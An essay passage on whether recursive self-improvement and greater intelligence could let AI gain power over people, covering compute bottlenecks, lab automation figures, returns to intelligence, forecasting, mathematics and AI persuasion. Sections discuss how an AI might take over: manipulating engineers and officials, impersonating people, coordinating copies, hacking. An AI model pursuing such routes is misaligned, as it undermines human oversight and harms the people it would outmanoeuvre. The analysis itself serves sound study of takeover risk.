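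Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). In that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, that would suggest they could easily substitute compute for researchers.

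In Whitfill and Wu's basic model, σ was 2.58, so an explosion driven by software alone would be possible if λ were greater than β. Their second model assumes that researchers have to test ideas on models almost as large as the best existing ones, because methods that work on small models may fail on big ones. These experiments become more expensive as the best models grow. In this version σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require new ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

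The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from sources such as job advertisements. Even the basic model's result depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it another way, σ dropped to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

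The weakest figure is the amount of compute each company used for research. A news report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, but it also shows that outsiders know little about research compute, the most important quantity here.

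A shortage of compute for training could also slow AI progress. Many of the most valuable algorithmic improvements so far have worked much better on large models than on small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would raise capability only until they made full use of the available compute, and further gains would have to wait for more data centres. But Cunningham and colleagues mention that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, researchers might find different ones.

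Companies can also increase their compute. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and this loop could keep progress accelerating even if better software alone could not. It would be slower, because someone has to build and power the data centres, and it would depend on what they cost.

### More researchers or better ones

Most of these models treat a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few brilliant ones. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks this is implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

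Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't increase. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

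To estimate capability, he assumes an AI can do every research task shorter than its METR time horizon and none longer. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. METR's tasks are tidier than real research, so this method probably makes automation look easier than it is.

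Tadepalli divides growth in capability and growth in efficiency each by growth in research effort, after adjusting capability for how strongly AI and human tasks depend on one another. Both results must exceed 1 for an explosion. He gets 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both results exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

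The simulations do, however, show that researchers most need to measure how fast efficiency grows. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. None of the fifth with the slowest growth in efficiency met both conditions, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that growth range from about 9 per cent to more than threefold a year.

Tadepalli leaves out the compute that experiments need, so if Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, his results make an explosion look too likely. His model also assumes that AI never takes over research completely, and it treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as more efficient. Someone who expects AI to choose research directions much better than people do could reasonably think that his model understates the chance of an explosion.

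### What the laboratories report

Companies that build AI have better data than outside economists, but publish little of it. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Technical workers in a wider METR survey reported much smaller gains than Anthropic's staff, saying that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive.

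Anthropic's *R&D Automation Index* covers more than programming. Tadepalli describes how the company divided its work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted each by the time people spend on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 per cent of this work under human supervision in August 2026, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings and has not published the individual results, so outsiders cannot check them.

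Yet Anthropic also says in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's safety report, that it has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. This is compatible with the index. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. But writing code eight times as fast doesn't make an experiment finish sooner, and some of the extra code may not be worth much.

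METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its AI about twice as fast as a year ago. That could still be consistent with the system card if part of the faster pace came from extra staff and chips. The system card is more informative about recursive self-improvement because Anthropic tried to isolate AI's own contribution in it, but it is still the company's judgement about itself.

### Whether the idea still lacks any evidence

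In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (late November 2025), Mohamed El Louadi wrote that the empirical record contained "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion Good had described sixty years earlier. He classed recursive self-improvement as unobserved and without current impact. He wrote that attempts to make AI improve itself had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had come up with every major new design.

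He is still right about the explosion. The best score on the Epoch index has kept rising at the same rate while AI has taken on more of the research. The automation figures don't refute his point about major new designs either, because an AI can lead a quarter of a company's research work without having any of the important ideas.

His claim that self-improvement had no impact was doubtful even then. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on a language model, had already found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. The gain was tiny, but it was a case of AI speeding up the production of AI. By late 2026, with Claude leading a substantial share of Anthropic's research, the claim can no longer be defended. AI is now helping to improve AI, although people remain part of the process and nobody has shown that it can sustain its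 own acceleration.

Some of El Louadi's evidence was also weaker than it looked. He noted that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains had to shrink as models approached the top. He also presented a smooth curve of AI progress as a sign that there had been no acceleration, but he had calculated the curve from the growth of compute, using a formula that always gives a smooth result. The curve would have looked the same if AI had been speeding up its own development.

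El Louadi thinks sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical that one is coming. But for most of that time no AI could do any AI research, so believers and sceptics alike would have expected no explosion. The years since 2025 are a better test, but so far they are consistent with r being either a little below 1 or a little above it.

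## How much greater intelligence improves results

Recursive self-improvement would make a takeover more likely only if the smarter systems it produced also got better results outside AI research. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023), the political scientist Richard Hanania argued that on most problems they would not. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.) He called himself a complete novice on AI and later withdrew part of the argument.

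Hanania thinks extra intelligence stops helping when a problem is either too easy or too hard. Someone who already understands why 5 × 5 = 25 wouldn't understand it better by being smarter. On a hard problem, such as how America could bring democracy to China, he expects someone with an IQ of 120 to have more sensible ideas than someone with an IQ of 80, but he isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything. He also thinks no amount of intelligence would make Xi Jinping resign and dream of playing American football for the Kansas City Chiefs. He suspects that most problems are too easy or too hard in this way. He thinks people overrate intelligence because they focus on the narrow range of tasks that some humans can do and others can't, such as writing a great novel.

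Psychologists who design tests often use a formula called the Rasch model, which reproduces both effects:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d−a))

Here p is the chance of solving a problem, a is the solver's ability and d is the problem's difficulty, measured on the same scale.

| Problem | Chance of success | Chance with one more unit of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (d is 5 below a) | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Well matched (d equals a) | 50% | 73% |
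| Hard (d is 5 above a) | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The easy problem fits Hanania's description because it leaves almost no room for improvement. The hard problem fits it only at first. The first extra unit of ability raises the chance of solving it by about one percentage point, but the next unit adds more, and five units bring the chance to 50 per cent. Someone who looked only at the first unit would wrongly conclude that intelligence doesn't help.

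Some problems stay hard however capable the solver is, because they are impossible or because nobody can get the necessary information. Hanania would have to show that the problems standing between an AI and power are of this kind. Showing that most problems are of this kind wouldn't be enough, because an AI seeking power could choose the ones it was able to solve. An AI can also do some things that no human can. Until November 2026, neither humans nor AI seemed able to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

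### Planning without a perfect model

AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Hanania points out that this works because a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess. An AI that practised taking over a simulated world would learn only how to take over the simulation. To check whether the simulation was accurate, the AI would have to test it against reality, and he argues that this requires the control over the world that the AI is trying to gain.

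An AI could test some predictions by observation alone, as meteorologists do when they check their forecasts against the weather. It could predict prices or election results and see how often it was right. Observation is less useful for predicting how the world would respond to something that nobody has tried. For that an AI would need experiments, though many of them could be small, just as an online shop can show a new design to 1 per cent of its customers. An AI could practise persuading one official, but it could not rehearse how every government would react to an attempted takeover.

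Hanania also argues that human affairs are too complex to model. He takes from Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who wrote *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the idea that complexity grows exponentially with the number of variables. He gives the example of a party, where 3 people form 3 pairs but 6 people form 15. Those counts are correct, but n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is quadratic growth, not exponential. Doubling a large party roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

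The number of possible groups of two or more people grows exponentially with population. Three people can form 4 such groups, and six people can form 57. But most possible groups never meet. If each person deals with about 150 others, a country of n people contains about 75n relationships, and doubling its population only doubles the number of relationships.

A reader calling himself The Water Line gave a better reason to doubt the argument. A driver can get most of the way from Los Angeles to New York by heading north-east and steering away from any collision expected in the next five seconds, without modelling the thousands of drivers who have to avoid one another along the route. In the same way, a president can kill millions of people with nuclear weapons without understanding any of them. Hanania accepted this in his follow-up post, writing that complexity theory had seemed a useful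 way to think about the question but "that seems wrong now".

Another argument in his essay holds despite this concession. An AI that improvised, outwitting whoever stood in its way at each stage, would face harder opponents as it went on. Manipulating a few engineers is easier than taking over a state, and every delay gives people time to adjust and perhaps to build other AIs to defend themselves. How much this protects people depends on how quickly the AI's resources grow.

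### Einstein a thousand times faster

Hanania thought the psychologist Steven Pinker had made a better version of his argument a year earlier, in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker considers "general intelligence" a meaningless concept. To show that a superintelligence is at least possible, Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of other geniuses, with thousands of copies of each, and suggested they would soon be the main intellectual force on Earth.

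Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, for example, Einstein proposed world government as the only way to prevent humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker would not consider a machine superintelligent for making such proposals in seconds. He objected more generally that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching through them a thousand times faster would hardly help.

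If a theory is a string of n yes-or-no choices, there are 2ⁿ possible theories. A thousand is roughly 2¹⁰, so a thousandfold speed-up would let a scientist who had time to check every theory of up to 100 choices check every theory of up to 110. One of Aaronson's readers objected that the search would still run a thousand times faster. Both the reader and Pinker were right, because a search that originally took 10³⁰ years would now take 10²⁷, which is a thousand times faster but still impractically long.

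But scientists don't check every possible theory. Pinker says that progress depends on exploring the tiny part of the space of theories where true ones are likely to be, which takes judgement as well as speed. Aaronson answered that his imaginary AI is a sped-up simulation of Einstein, so it already has Einstein's judgement.

Judgement can matter far more than speed in a search of this kind. If a discovery requires 40 successive decisions with ten options each, there are 10⁴⁰ possible combinations. A thousandfold speed-up has the same effect as reducing that number to 10³⁷. A scientist who could rule out eight of the ten options at each step would have only 2⁴⁰ combinations left, about a trillion. Pinker's calculation is therefore an argument against expecting much from speed alone, but it doesn't apply to an AI that is better than people at telling which ideas are promising.

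The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that Einstein would have achieved much more with extra time. He imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity and atomic theory, and expected thousands of mediocre papers. Davis thought a faster Einstein might have written his great papers within a week, but that nobody could be confident about what would have followed. Einstein spent his last three decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked, which supports Davis's doubt. Aaronson accepts that Einstein might not have produced much more in a thousand years at his peak, but calls this a radical position and not a sensible default.

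### Waiting for experiments

Pinker also objected that the physical world limits how fast particle accelerators, laboratories and clinical trials produce data, so making scientists a thousand times faster would not speed up science by the same factor. Kelly made the same point against what he called "thinkism".

A more intelligent scientist may need fewer experiments. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely explanations for a disease and each experiment takes a week. Testing them one at a time would take about 512 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. If every experiment instead ruled out half of the remaining explanations, ten weeks would be enough. An experiment with two possible results can't do better than that on average, so even a perfect reasoner would need ten weeks unless it could run experiments in parallel or find ones with more than two possible results.

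Sometimes the data needed for a discovery already exist, but nobody has understood them. One of Aaronson's readers, Mateus Araújo, argued that special relativity needed only Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, which was in place by 1862. If so, a superintelligence could have found it 43 years before Einstein did. This is a fair example of a discovery that more thought could have produced sooner, although physicists would still have needed experiments to know that the theory was true. Nobody knows how many such discoveries could be made from today's data, and that number largely determines how much a superintelligence could achieve before it had to run its own experiments.

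### How chaos limits prediction

Some systems remain unpredictable even to someone who knows exactly how they work. In a *chaotic* system, such as the weather or three stars orbiting one another, tiny errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If the error starts at ε and doubles every T days, it reaches the largest tolerable size, E, after

t = T × log₂(E/ε)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useless once its error exceeds 10 degrees. An initial error of a hundredth of a degree gives about 20 days of useful forecast (2 × log₂ 1,000). Instruments a thousand times more precise would add about 20 days, a million times more precise about 40, and a billion times more precise about 60. Real weather is harder to predict than this, because the smallest errors double much faster than large ones.

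Greater intelligence can't make up for the missing measurements. A better forecaster can remove errors caused by a faulty model and may combine old observations more cleverly, but once the model is perfect, only better instruments can extend the forecast. If politics and markets are chaotic in the same way, a plan that depends on their exact state several years ahead will fail however intelligent the planner is.

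Chaos matters much less to a planner who can keep adjusting. In the example above, somebody who could correct course every day would never need more than a day's forecast. Long-run averages can also be predictable when details aren't, which is why anyone can forecast that January in Moscow will be cold. And chaos hinders everyone, so a forecast slightly better than an opponent's is still an advantage. The limit on prediction is therefore a stronger argument against a perfect long-range plan than against a takeover.

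### No free lunch

Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to use information to reach a goal in an environment, so there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". For example, a plan that is clever under professional basketball rules can be stupid under college rules. He concluded that engineers will produce better and better gadgets but no all-purpose superintelligence.

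The computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar-sounding result in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A three-digit example shows why. Someone sees the first two digits of a sequence of noughts and ones and has to guess the third. Always guessing that the second digit will repeat is right for four of the eight possible sequences (000, 011, 100 and 111), and always guessing the opposite is right for the other four. If all eight sequences are equally likely, no rule can beat a coin toss, and learning from experience is impossible.

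The theorem doesn't rule out general intelligence in the real world, because it gives equal weight to every possible problem, and almost all of those are noise in which the past doesn't help predict the future. In reality, dropped objects fall, nearby places have similar weather and children resemble their parents. A method that looks for such regularities does better than chance on a huge variety of real tasks, and does worse in hypothetical worlds unlike ours.

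Many regularities also appear in more than one field. The same statistics apply to medicine and finance, and the same logic applies to proofs and computer programs. This lets one mind, or one AI, be good at many things. Humans, for example, can do algebra and fly aeroplanes, though evolution never selected them for either.

Pinker also complained that no logician had defined an ideal general intelligence. One of Aaronson's readers offered AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the best expected result. It shows that the concept of a superintelligence is coherent, but not that anyone can build one, because no computer could run AIXI.

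A weaker version of Pinker's point is still reasonable. An AI that has learned the regularities of mathematics hasn't necessarily learned those of diplomacy, so it may be far better than humans at mathematics and worse than them at diplomacy. Experiments are needed to find out how much its ability transfers, because this can't be derived from the theorem.

### Games

Games provide the cleanest measurements of how much greater intelligence improves results, because researchers can change a program's computing power and count its wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained many programs to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. A program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time, as long as neither was close to perfect.

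Jones noticed that a simple contest gives the same result. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, the first has two-thirds of the numbers and so wins two-thirds of the time. A player with ten times the opponent's compute wins about 91 per cent of games, and a player with 99 times as much wins 99 per cent.

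Each doubling of compute adds about 120 points to a player's Elo rating but requires twice as much additional compute as the last. Boaz Barak made a similar point in his comments on Aaronson's debate, observing that a language model ten times larger is usually only somewhat better. Better methods can improve results without extra compute. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish added a small neural network that judges positions better, and the chess program gained around 100 points on ordinary computers.

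Games also limit how much greater intelligence can improve results. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so no intelligence could beat a perfect checkers player. The best chess programs draw against each other so often that tournament organisers make them start from unbalanced positions, yet they beat every human almost every time. The limit in chess is too far above human play to protect people from losing, and people had studied the game for centuries without knowing how far below that limit they were.

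### Forecasting

Forecasting world events should have a lower ceiling, because much of the future depends on information that nobody has. Researchers usually measure forecasts by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone could gather, an event has a 30 per cent chance. The best possible forecaster says 30 per cent and can expect a score of

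0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

Suppose an event has a 30 per cent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster would say 30 per cent and could expect a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21. Someone who says 40 per cent can expect 0.22. Most of both scores comes from luck that neither could foresee, so even a perfect forecaster would score only slightly better than a decent one.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute used its ForecastBench test to compare language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. After adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, where lower is better. The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from the end of 2025 to early 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not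 *meaningfully* outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, and only a clear and lasting lead would refute them. But even a small lead could be valuable to someone who made thousands of decisions, just as a casino profits from a tiny advantage on each bet.

People have found AI's progress in mathematics especially hard to forecast. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, might come in 2050. Events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten, so this one surprise proves little about the superforecasters' skill.

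### Mathematics

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no experiments and software can check an answer with certainty. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

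The quality of these manuscripts varies. OpenAI withdrew three within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one, and the other two relied on it. The company revised another fourteen (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty in his own field, found seven relevant and noted that only one had been formally checked by computer. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had been checked this way (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

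Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can tell how the benefit of greater intelligence varies with a problem's difficulty. If the model failed mainly on the problems mathematicians consider hardest, more intelligence might solve those too. If it failed at random, luck and the choice of problems may explain more of its success.

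One of the October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeta function, which is connected with prime numbers, equals zero only at points whose "real part" is exactly ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The proof shows only that the function has no zeros with a real part above ⅞. Human experts have since worked through it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that the proof combines many ideas that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. If he is right, anyone who could combine known ideas well enough could have proved a major result, as we would expect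 if returns to intelligence are high.

The proof of the full hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge released on 20 November, consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. No person could read it all. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced "full confidence" in the proof on four grounds:

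- Experts had already vetted the Lean version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis and not a similar-looking statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general one. The proof is almost certainly correct, but nobody fully understands it. In December no journal had yet published a complete human-readable account, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). The institute's rules require publication and at least two years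 of scrutiny, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

It is harder to say how much of the achievement is due to Claude. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. In a note quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps that he had not yet mastered. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, although its attempt produced a related result. The change within three months could reflect a better model, a better human idea or both.

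Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had shared a 900-page draft proof with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. He wrote it without AI, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, the problem was within human ability, and Claude's result would show that AI can match the best human work on the hardest problems and do it faster, but not that AI can solve problems no human could.

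An AI's clear superiority in mathematics might not carry over to other work. Understanding AI raises the possibility of models that can solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Wedding planning has no equivalent of the software that checks each step of a formal proof, and the planner learns only once whether the guests enjoyed the event.

### Laboratory science

AI can learn a lot from existing biological data, but collecting new data can take decades. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins in minutes instead of months, often about as accurately as a laboratory can measure them. Its developers trained it on well over 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over about fifty years. Without those structures, even a more intelligent system would have had much less to learn from.

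Testing can take far longer than thinking. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised it in December, after trials in tens of thousands of people. An AI that did the design in a second would have saved two days out of eleven months. It could have saved much more if it had predicted the trial results well enough for regulators to shorten the trials, but nobody would have known its predictions were reliable without running trials to check them.

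It can also be hard to tell how much of a discovery is an AI's own work. Suppose biologists studied an enzyme for four years and shared their results with an AI, which then worked out what the enzyme does. Much of the discovery would have come from the biologists' laboratory work, so the case would be weak evidence of what an AI could find without such work.

### Human ability and achievement

The only direct evidence of how general intelligence affects success in life comes from differences between people, and the results depend on what researchers count as success. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets, Lubinski and Benbow, 2010) reviewed studies that followed children who scored in the top 1 per cent on mathematical tests at about age thirteen. Decades later, those in the top quarter of this group had earned more doctorates, published more scientific papers and registered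 more patents than those in the bottom quarter. At least in science, this counts against Hanania's suspicion that differences among very clever people hardly matter.

Income follows a different pattern. *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on military tests taken as teenagers. Higher earners had higher scores up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, scores levelled off, and the top 1 per cent scored slightly lower than those just below them. Luck, family background and the choice of career may matter more at the top. Clever people may also prefer interesting work to the best-paid work, in which case the plateau reflects their preferences rather than a limit on what they could earn.

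Neither result can predict what a superintelligence would achieve. Hanania and his readers discuss an AI with an IQ of 1,000, but IQ is a ranking, not a quantity like height. Psychologists set the average at 100 and define 15 points as one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The most intelligent of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. A score of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, so there is nobody to compare the AI with.

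Extending a trend that far would be unreliable even with a proper scale. Two possible rules for achievement are y = x and y = x / (1 + 0.05x), where x is the number of standard deviations above average intelligence. At x = 3, about the limit of most studies, the second rule gives a result only 13 per cent lower than the first. That difference could easily disappear in noisy data, so a study of human beings could fit both rules equally well. At x = 60, however, the first rule gives 60 and the second gives 15, and the second stays below 20 however large x becomes.

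People also differ from one another in far fewer ways than an AI could differ from them. Their brains are similar in size and speed, and none of them can copy themselves or work for a century without sleep. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is wider, since chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of human ones and far less power over the world. But humans also have language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and nobody knows how to separate the effect of those from the effect of a better brain.

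## Whether superior intelligence is enough to gain power over people

An AI that solves problems better than anyone would still have to turn that ability into power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that people confuse the two when they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains. By that definition, he says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill at abstract reasoning, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, and physicists don't run the world. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, not because he can outthink them.

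Patel thinks intelligence is much more closely tied to power in groups than in individuals. Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, he says that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. (Comparisons between countries are weak evidence about causes, because rich countries can afford the schools and healthcare that raise test scores.) Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, rather than one AI to outthink the world.

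Several readers replied that one AI can be a large group. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Patel's essay also appeared, imagines thousands of copies of an AI working together toward the same goals and differing only in their current tasks. Copies could also share memories, so each would know what the others had learned. Copies with a common goal would have much less need for the schools, contracts and police that a country uses to get millions of strangers to cooperate.

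But copies also make the same mistakes. If 101 people independently judge a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If 101 copies of an AI are equally accurate but always agree, their majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Copying therefore adds much more labour than judgement, unless the copies start from different information.

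The reply also doesn't answer Patel's point about authority, because authority depends on other people's willingness to obey. A million copies of an AI have no votes and no legal right to own anything. They would have to use other people's authority, by advising or impersonating them, or find a way to do without it. But people could still lose control under Patel's own forecast. If automated firms outcompete all the others, this could happen gradually, in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, without any AI outwitting people.

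### Planning years ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI may become far better than people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking. But they think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals of its own and people who use AI for short-term work. They picture two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. A takeover would require the second firm to win easily, and they doubt that it would.

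One of Barak and Edelman's reasons is the limit on prediction described earlier, which makes extra intelligence less useful the further ahead a plan reaches. An AI adviser could explain why a firm should sell a product at a loss to gain customers, and a human could check the reasoning. But an AI chief executive might have a plan that could be justified only by a huge tree of moves and countermoves, like a sacrifice in chess. They doubt that such a plan would work in an unpredictable world or that a company's board would trust it.

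Barak and Edelman also draw on test scores from the Swedish army. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it and earned three times as much. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. But the average doctor is also far below the top 0.1 per cent, so the same reasoning would imply that processing information quickly isn't the key to medicine either. Chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the firm, from about 0.4 at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest, which suggests that intelligence does help with bigger jobs.

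Their other reason is that it is hard to train an AI to do long tasks. Developers often train an AI by rewarding it when it succeeds, and a long task gives it many chances to fail before it earns any reward. If every step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, an AI gets through 100 steps 37 per cent of the time but gets through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, which leaves it almost no successes to learn from.

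AI agents have since become much better at long tasks, so developers have overcome a good deal of the difficulty of training AI to work through long sequences of steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, recently had OpenAI's models try to break into a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that half of GPT-6 Astra's runs took more than 42.6 hours, and that the model succeeded in every run it completed.

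The argument about prediction holds up better. A break-in has a clear test of success, so Barak and Edelman would class it as short-term work however many hours it took. They define long-term goals as ones that take years and involve many people who react to what the planner does. Five years of full-time work is about 10,000 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon would have to double nearly ten times to reach that. At the recent rate, those doublings would take about three years, but a computer can't score a five-year political strategy as it can METR's tasks.

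One reader objected that an AI has to find only one long-range plan that people can't match, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that every such plan fails. A takeover also might not need a long-range plan, because an AI could take short steps and adjust after each one. The short-term skills in which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel include hacking and marketing, both of which can bring power. Their case then depends on people using similar AI for defence, early and well enough to cancel the advantage.

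### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with manipulating people. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows how little a large advantage in intelligence can achieve. But unlike dogs, people respond to arguments, and researchers have now measured how much better AI is at making them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Half the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. As a baseline, other participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

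| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
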